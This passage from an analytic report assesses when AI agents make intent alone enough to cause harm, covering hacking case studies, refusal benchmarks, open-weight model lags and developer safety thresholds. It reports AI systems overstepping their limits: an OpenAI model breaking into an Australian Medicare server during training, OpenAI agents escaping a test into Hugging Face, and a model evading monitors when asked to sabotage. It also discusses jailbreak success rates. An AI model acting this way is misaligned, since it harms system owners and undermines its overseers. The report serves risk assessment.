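The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

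Singer's formula for threat multiplies its factors, but Guru and colleagues chose to add the factors in their score so that a case would still register when one was missing or unclear. They give the example of an inexperienced user who, while experimenting, accidentally gets an agent to produce code that can spread between computers. Multiplying by an intent of zero would hide that case from the people who improve the safeguards. Because the score is a sum, it measures how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed, so the rise from 33 to 56 per cent is not evidence that more attacks succeeded.

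The number of techniques a person used was a poor guide to their risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in risk. An agent that knows all the standard techniques can offer them to anyone, and skill made little difference to how many a person used. The least skilled people used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

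The researchers think that scaffolding will identify dangerous attackers better than the number of techniques they use. Their main example is the Chinese campaign of 2025, which got the maximum score of 100. The group behind it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and some low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its scaffold let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with few interruptions. Claude Code alone didn't set the group apart, since 80 per cent of the accounts used it.

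This idea is plausible but has little evidence behind it, and most of that comes from one campaign. The study could count techniques across all 832 accounts, but it had no comparable count of scaffolds because the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack. The study's other marker of dangerous attackers was lateral movement. Accounts that used it scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts, but the gap is partly due to the scoring, which gives such techniques extra weight.

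The finding about scaffolds also seems to conflict with the September report, in which Anthropic says that what now separates state hackers from criminals is "no longer sophistication but intent". If a good scaffold makes an attacker dangerous, and building one takes skill, then competence still separates attackers from one another. The two claims are compatible only if good scaffolds are easy to get. Anthropic found several groups using attack scaffolds that anyone can download, or versions of them. It's less clear whether those scaffolds work as well for beginners.

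### What other observers saw

Google's threat intelligence group investigates attacks on the company's customers and misuse of its Gemini models. The group's reports suggest that the change came a little later than Anthropic's first announcement implied. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 attackers were mostly using AI to speed up target research, deception and malware writing.

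By May, Google was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial" in scale, based on work inside victims' networks and data from Gemini. It had also found a criminal with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which it believed the criminal had developed with AI. The criminal planned to use the tool against many victims, but Google may have stopped the campaign in time, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

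Google's September findings included a case similar to Anthropic's. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* that attackers took over a cloud system and then used agents to help plan, build and run a large-scale campaign to collect passwords in less than six hours. In November Google wrote that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous agents.

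This is useful support because Google doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. But Google has a commercial interest too. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post that accompanied the November findings, also promotes a Google security product that runs on Gemini.

There is less outside evidence on the individual cases. Anthropic notes that the Russian group reached some of its victims through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and that Microsoft described the same method in July 2026. Microsoft's description makes it more likely that the attacks took place as Anthropic says, but it doesn't show that agents carried them out.

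Figures for hacking as a whole are even less specific. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent of cases, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. The rise is consistent with agents making flaws easier to exploit, but the figure covers all breaches, including those in which AI played no part.

### A breach that nobody asked for

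The best-confirmed case involved no malicious person. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating a model for internal use. The model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it reached a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health system. In a notice described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the website's server run instructions without an account or password.

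OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the model entered parts of the system without permission. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it also wrote files to an internal server, and investigators were still looking into this in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found any sign that the model reached patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

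The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a different incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports.

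The agent broke into a government system while pursuing an innocent goal, so it wasn't a human-launched rogue agent. Singer's formula, which treats harm as the result of human intent, would put the threat at zero, but the harm came from how the agent pursued its goal. Guru and colleagues' additive score would at least have flagged the case.

The breach also suggests that a malicious owner who wants an agent to break into a website may need very little skill. This agent broke in while looking up healthcare costs, and no expert pointed it at the weakness or told it how to get in. But the website existed to give information to the public, so breaking into it is very different from robbing a well-defended bank. The model also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) notes, so an ordinary customer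 might not have got the same behaviour by asking for it.

### People still chose the targets

In the Medicare breach, nobody chose the target, and nobody looked at what the agent had done for about two months. In the malicious operations, by contrast, Anthropic writes that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. The Changsha group was a partial exception, because one set of its agents added newly discovered systems to the list for their next search, and another collected public documents on a schedule with no human involved. But people had decided what those agents should look for, and generally took over when the agents found a way into a network.

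All of these attackers used agents more as a manager uses staff, unlike ChaosGPT's owner, who typed in a goal and left the agent to pursue it. The most autonomous operations did not necessarily do the most damage. Anthropic says that in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

Attackers may have stayed involved because their agents needed help. Somebody has to check the work of an agent that invents passwords, and to tell an agent with poor judgement which data is valuable. If that is the reason, people will step back as agents improve. But a spy has orders about whom to spy on, and an extortionist wants to collect the ransom personally, so both would probably keep making the main decisions even if their agents could make them equally well. Their involvement is therefore only weak evidence that agents still need human help.

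The published cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. The 832 accounts are only those banned accounts for which it had enough detail. The cases show that such attacks are possible, but nobody can work out a success rate from either set, because attackers who gave up quickly are mostly missing.

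The sample also leaves out some of the most capable attackers. Mishcon de Reya points out that they may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using another company's models or open-weight ones. An agent launched at home on an open-weight model and left to run on its own would not appear in Anthropic's records.

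## 2026: access, safeguards and freely downloadable models

The attackers in Anthropic's September report used models that anyone could pay for. The company already had a model that was much better at hacking, but had given it only to selected organisations. Perhaps a sufficiently competent agent already exists, at least for breaking into computers, but the people who would misuse it can't get it. If so, access has replaced competence as the limit since 2023.

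This argument is strongest for hacking, where the evidence of competence is best. It holds only as long as nobody releases an equally capable model without the restrictions.

### Telling a refusal from a failure

When an agent leaves a harmful task undone, it may have refused the task or merely bungled it, and forecasts depend on which.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is an early test that separates competence from intent. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variations in wording and detail bring the total to 440. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. The tools are simulated, so no email is sent. Each task also has a harmless version. In the harmless version of the forger task, the agent has to email a consulate about a lost passport.

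The refusal rate is the share of tasks that the agent turns down at any point. The harm score, from 0 to 100 per cent, measures how much of the harmful work it completes, mostly by fixed checks such as whether the email went to the right address. The researchers ran the tasks as ordinary requests and again with a simple attack on the model's safeguards:

| Model | Refused (ordinary) | Harm score (ordinary) | Refused (attack) | Harm score (attack) |
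|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

If an agent refuses a share r of tasks and averages c on the rest, its harm score should be about (1 − r) × c. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet under attack, r was 16.7 per cent and c was 81.9 per cent, which gives 68 per cent, very close to the measured score. The model scored 82 per cent on the harmless counterparts of these tasks, so the attack removed most of its refusals without making it less capable.

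Taken alone, Claude's harm score of 13.5 per cent on ordinary requests could reflect either refusals or a lack of skill. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed much like Claude on ordinary requests, but under attack it refused less than Claude and still achieved less, so lack of skill was probably a larger part of what held it back.

The two measures aren't fully separate. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task and then did something milder, such as writing a tweet that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. The tasks were also easy, needing two to eight tools each, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say the tasks measure only basic abilities. A score of 82 per cent is therefore no evidence that an agent in 2024 could have carried out a long attack.

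Later benchmarks used more realistic settings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that none of the 16 agents tested on Agent-SafetyBench's 2,000 cases scored above 60 per cent for safety. It also reports that on SafePro, which covers 51 occupations, telling agents to be safe cut unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 per cent.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a mobile phone. Several small open-weight models refused none of the harmful tasks, and the much larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2 per cent at the first step. Commercial agents recognised openly malicious requests but missed most of those whose purpose was hidden. Some agents also accepted a task and refused partway through, so checking only the first reply understates how often they refuse.

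*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, records "safe refusal" and "incapable" as separate outcomes. Agents caused harm by misunderstanding the task in 47.7 per cent of the 6,015 harmful runs, and by carrying out a harmful operation they should have refused in 25.1 per cent. Incompetence can therefore cause harm as well as prevent it, though an attacker can't rely on an agent's misunderstandings to damage the intended target.

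### What developers held back in 2026

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something its owner never intended, such as take control of the computer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

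On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore restricts individual requests rather than customers, and the restriction depends on how well the system identifies dangerous requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also require customers to register before using the models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in an AI newsletter.

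Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei also writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards, which is true of a model that stays on its developer's computers.

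Some evidence suggests that the restrictions worked. In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos in the report was one case of illicit distillation, which is training another model on their outputs.

This is what one would expect if access were the limit, but the evidence is fairly thin. The report covers activity up to August, so Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of that period. Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. Withholding the best model did not protect the companies that attackers were already robbing with cheaper ones, and those attackers may also have had little reason to try harder for better models.

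### A lag of about six months

None of these restrictions covers open-weight models, so the argument that access is the limit on harmful agents depends on how far those models lag behind the best closed ones.

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made this comparison in July 2026 and found that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month estimate came from simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack.

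Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives a newer estimate from 16 October. It puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag in general ability is shorter, and Epoch AI estimated in May that it had averaged four months since January.

The lag was also shorter for the single skill of building exploits. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found the model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the leap Mythos Preview had made, and within weeks GLM-5.3 very nearly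 matched it at this skill.

Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag between closed and open models for hacking as a whole. If Anthropic held back an ability on 30 November 2026, anyone who can download a model would then have it around the end of May 2027. With AISI's range, the date would fall between the end of March and the end of June. If time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, a six-month lag means the best open models can manage tasks about a third as long as the best closed ones.

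The same ability will take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI models within a year of their release. On that estimate, people could run a model with this ability at home by late 2027.

Restrictions might lengthen the lag. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities extracted from American models through fraudulent accounts and networks that hide the customer's identity. If this is right, a model that nobody outside its developer can use is also harder to copy. But a pause by one company could shorten the lag if open-weight developers keep working. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a quarter of the six-month lead. OpenAI and Google have announced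 no such delay.

Even if open models always stay six months behind closed models, they still reach the same levels of ability six months later. If a certain level is enough to do serious harm, restricting access to a better closed model doesn't help once an open model has reached that level.

### What the open models refuse, and what they can do

Tests in 2026 found that the leading open-weight models rarely refused to help with hacking, and that they differed a good deal in skill:

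| Model | Refusals | Skill at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Occasional | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated company network |
| GLM-5.2 | Most openly malicious questions, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks | Reached step 11 of 32 on that network, on average |
| Kimi K3 | Did not prevent it from attempting attacks | Reached step 17 on average and finished one run in 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Attackers got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time | Built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts |

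The row for GLM-5.2 shows why a refusal rate should come with a description of the task. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that the model refused most of 30 questions that stated a malicious purpose. But it always complied when testers gave it a flaw and asked for an exploit without mentioning a malicious purpose. Security researchers make the same request for good reasons, so refusing everyone would also block legitimate work. A company that controls access can try to find out who is asking, but a downloaded model can judge only the text of the request.

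Even these figures overstate the obstacle to a determined person. CAISI tested the models with their trained refusals in place, and notes that someone who downloads a model can remove them. In *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models at home says that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200.

The simulated network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that an attack on it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The two best closed models on general release completed it in six and seven of 10 attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way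 in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the success rate against a real company would presumably be lower.

Kimi K3 also failed to build an exploit of the most serious kind for any of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, while the best closed models built one for 20 of the flaws on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that the alarm about open models might be greater than the threat. That looked less convincing a month later. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. (Anthropic and the two institutes ran the test differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.) On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 6 per cent. GLM-5.2,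 released two months earlier, had scored zero.

One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is much closer than AgentHarm to what a malicious owner would want, although the researcher presumably knew how to set up such a test.

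CAISI, which doesn't share Anthropic's commercial reason to warn people about a free competitor, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai itself had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. It scored 54.4 per cent on the Chrome test, which gives credit for partial exploits, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

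### The House chairmen's warning

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The findings mostly concern American companies that have come to depend on these models, including Airbnb and DoorDash, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly hacking.

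They have a point about building exploits, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for hacking in general is only a month older than their report. Their main evidence is Anthropic's analysis and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, so the report adds little independent support on this question. They also want Congress to help build American alternatives, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

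Their most useful addition is a real case. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a freely available Chinese tool for AI-driven security testing, running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are accurate, the attacker did serious damage without needing anything restricted, or even the best open model. The reports don't establish how skilled the attacker was.

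The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, but weaker evidence that nobody is misusing the model. A month is a short time to discover and investigate a break-in, and the developer has no record of what an attacker asked a downloaded model.

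### Can defenders use the six months?

One reply is that a lag gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

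Users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the fix, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anthropic had found much the same with Mythos Preview, which built eight exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. More frequent fixes therefore protect people who update quickly but may endanger those who don't. The developer jyn, who thinks the defenders' head start is running out, says deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains.

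Open models also help defenders, including the many organisations that Anthropic did not select. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Mozilla can send a repair to its users within days, so the six months probably help it a lot. They probably do little for a hospital running equipment that nobody has updated for years.

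### The cost of computers

Another reply is that a free model still needs an expensive computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, so ChaosGPT's owner could not have run it on a laptop. That much memory requires about 20 H200 processors, the type CAISI used to run GLM-5.2.

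Using a model through its developer's online service is much cheaper than running it privately. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices. A thousand attempts with the DeepSeek model would cost less than $1,200, which would hardly deter a criminal gang. But developers can monitor the customers of these services and close their accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid this monitoring has to buy or rent processors, so cost limits private use of the largest models more than it limits their use in general.

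### Stolen keys

Restrictions on who may use a closed model also fail if attackers can pass as someone else. AI companies identify a customer's programs by an API key, a secret code tied to the customer's account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective stole such keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner had already passed any checks required for access.

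Trained refusals and filters apply to a request no matter who sends it, so a stolen key gets an attacker past a list of approved customers more easily than past the safeguards on Fable 5. A key stolen from a member of Glasswing could have been especially useful to an attacker, although Anthropic found no malicious hacking with any Mythos model.

Criminals who are content with an open-weight model don't need stolen keys. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. One analyst replied that the hackers did not yet have the skill to do what they wanted.

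## How much capability makes intent enough

How capable an agent must be before an attacker needs only intent, and no skill, depends on the harm the attacker wants to do. An agent that can steal a small company's customer records may be no use to somebody who wants to destroy humanity.

An agent is capable enough for a given harm if a person with no special skill could probably cause that harm by giving the agent a goal and whatever an ordinary person can buy. "Probably" here means succeeding at least once in all the attempts the person can afford, so an agent that usually fails may still be capable enough.

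### Three kinds of harm

Data theft from a small company is a bounded crime, which ends when the thief has the data. An agent that sustains itself for months has to keep going while people try to stop it. A catastrophe is harder to define. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities that call for extra safeguards at the company, puts "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Rough requirements for the three look like this:

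| | Data theft from a small company | Agent that sustains itself for 90 days | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | About 20 hours of skilled work | Mostly short jobs, repeated for 90 days | Perhaps 10,000 hours for a weapon |
| Reliability | 1 per cent per target may do | Over 99 per cent survival each day | One success from a few attempts |
| Resources | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Processors and an income to pay for them | A laboratory and materials for a weapon; mostly processors for an attack on software |
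| Physical steps | None | Few or none | Many for a weapon, few for software |
| Met in December 2026? | Yes, for someone who knows a little; unproven for a beginner | Not without an owner's help | Not for a weapon; not shown for software |

The 20 hours is AISI's estimate of how long an expert would take to attack its simulated company network. The best public models already complete that attack more often than not. The 10,000 hours correspond to Bostrom's imaginary project of five semi-skilled people working for a year, and a real weapon could take far more or less time.

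The main doubt about the theft is how the agent would get in. AISI judged that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. Criminals often get that access with a stolen password, and a beginner may not know where to find one. The beginner could ask the agent, and OpenAI's agent did find a way into the Medicare website on its own. But most of the known thieves had some experience, so the evidence is strong only for people who know roughly what they are doing.

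An agent running on an open-weight model could probably already spend months sending abuse or trying stolen passwords if its owner paid for a processor and restarted it after crashes. Without an owner, it would have to earn money, pass identity checks and stay hidden, and no agent is publicly known to have done all three together.

A person who supplies only a goal still can't use agents to build a weapon that kills thousands. Agents with 27-hour time horizons would probably fail most 500-hour jobs, let alone 10,000-hour ones, and somebody would have to do the laboratory work. An attack on software is a more likely route to catastrophe. OpenAI writes that exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". No agent has shown that it could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by attacking software, but agents are improving faster at such attacks than at anything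 that needs a laboratory.

### Many cheap attempts

Suppose each attempt at a crime has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^N

This is the formula from the unilateralist's curse, with attempts in place of people. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts give a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success, and the attacker can expect about five. An even chance takes 69 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance, 500 attempts still give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

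Low reliability therefore offers little protection when failed attempts are cheap. At AISI's prices, 500 long attempts with Claude Opus would cost about $42,500, which a criminal gang could afford.

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that models able to run longer by themselves make brute-force attacks possible, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These attacks rely on repeated attempts. OpenAI's models had also become more accurate. Their score on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems, rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

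An improvement like this matters most to an attacker with only one target, whose chance of success nearly triples. An attacker who needs just one success from ten equally easy and independent targets already had a 96 per cent chance with the weaker model. Forecasters may therefore be wrong to wait for agents to become reliable, since many criminals may not need reliable agents.

A single person can't make 500 attempts at a catastrophe, because each would take too much time and money. But if different people make ten serious attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Even a low success rate is therefore a terrible risk to the public if one success kills thousands.

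### Attempts with the same weaknesses

The figure of 99 per cent is based on independent attempts, so it doesn't hold for repeated attempts with one model. Every copy has the same gaps in its skill, as METR found with GPT-5.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model's methods suit a certain kind of defence at all. If they do, each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If they don't, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 1 per cent chance of success, and 500 attempts still bring five successes on average. But the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance. The attacker has about a 90 per cent chance of getting no victims and a 10 per cent chance of getting about 50.

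That helps a bank with unusual defences more than it helps society, because many companies run the same software, and an agent that can break into one can break into the others. An attacker can also make the attempts less alike by switching to another model or scaffold, or by waiting a few months for a better release.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. In September 2026 OpenAI tested whether jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, could get help with hacking from GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every new jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working on Astra, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

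But an attack usually needs more than one harmful answer. If it needed two and each required a separate successful jailbreak, only 0.7 per cent of attempts would get both. If a single jailbreak worked for every request, the figure would stay at 8.5 per cent. This is why universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, are so valuable to attackers. OpenAI uses automated attacks to look for them before attackers find them.

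Failed attempts on a closed model may also make later ones less likely to succeed, because OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Somebody who runs an open-weight model privately can fail a thousand times without the developer noticing.

### When detection ends the run

Time works against an agent that has to stay hidden. If it has a chance s of getting through each day undetected, its chance of lasting d days is s^d:

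| Chance of surviving each day | After 10 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 90% | 40% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 69% |

An agent with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each day has only a 16 per cent chance of lasting 90 days. It would need a daily survival rate of 99.2 per cent to have an even chance of lasting that long. Defenders can therefore stop most long runs even if they have only a small chance of stopping the agent on any given day.

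Defences have to be much better to stop short attacks than long ones. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of going unnoticed each day has a 99.7 per cent chance of copying a database undetected if the job takes three hours. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about two months after it happened. Detection that slow could stop a long campaign but would come far too late to prevent a theft.

The daily risk won't be constant in practice. An agent is most exposed when it moves money or breaks into something, while a model planning on a private computer does nothing that a bank or target could detect. A year-long plan might include only 20 exposed days. With a 98 per cent chance of staying hidden on each of them, the agent would have a 67 per cent chance of staying hidden throughout.

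Copies of one agent tend to use the same methods and leave similar traces, so a defender who recognises one can search for the rest. This makes extra copies less useful to the owner than they would be if each copy's survival were independent. In that case, ten copies that each had a 16 per cent chance of lasting 90 days would give an 83 per cent chance that at least one lasted. The owner can start again after a shutdown, unless the traces lead the police to them.

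Developers can also monitor how their closed models are used. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra in which the model works with tools, and can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. An attacker could make the same request, so the daily chance of detection may fall as models improve.

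### What the developers' thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the 2025 definitions when it assessed Astra in September.

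| Threshold | Wording or content | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | Help for people "with basic technical backgrounds" | Help to a person |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Action without a person |
| OpenAI: biology, High | Meaningful help to "novice" actors | Help to a person |
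| OpenAI: biology, Critical | Help for an expert with a new threat, or a full production cycle "without human intervention" | Either |
| OpenAI: hacking, Critical | Unknown flaws exploited "without human intervention", or new attacks "given only a high level desired goal" | Action without a person |
| Google: weapons | Help for actors with low to medium resources | Help to a person |
| Google: hacking | Help with high-impact attacks | Help to a person |

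The Google rows are based on Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google also has an autonomy threshold, but it concerns AI research. A model reaches it if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

The thresholds for weapons don't describe a person who has only intent. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google's wording is about resources rather than skill, so it could cover an expert with little money. All of these people would still have to do much of the work. A model can therefore cross such a threshold without making ChaosGPT's owner dangerous. That is sensible for an early warning, but it means we can't use the thresholds to judge when intent alone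 is enough.

Google's measure for hacking is more ambiguous than the table suggests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes it as how much a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. An agent that did everything itself would reduce that cost, but so would one that only saved an expert's time.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking comes closest to answering this question, because it describes a model given "a high level desired goal", which is what an owner supplies by typing a goal and leaving. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had, the first time it had rated a model Critical. Two days later it released Astra to the public with the model's most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

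Several test results support the rating. On a test built from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra also found and used two others that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

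A model can be rated Critical by meeting either half of the definition. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which matches the half about flaws. The other half requires that someone could type a broad goal and get a complete attack on a well-protected target, and the published tests don't establish that. Finding the flaws is probably the harder part technically, but an attack also requires choosing targets and finding a way to profit from them.

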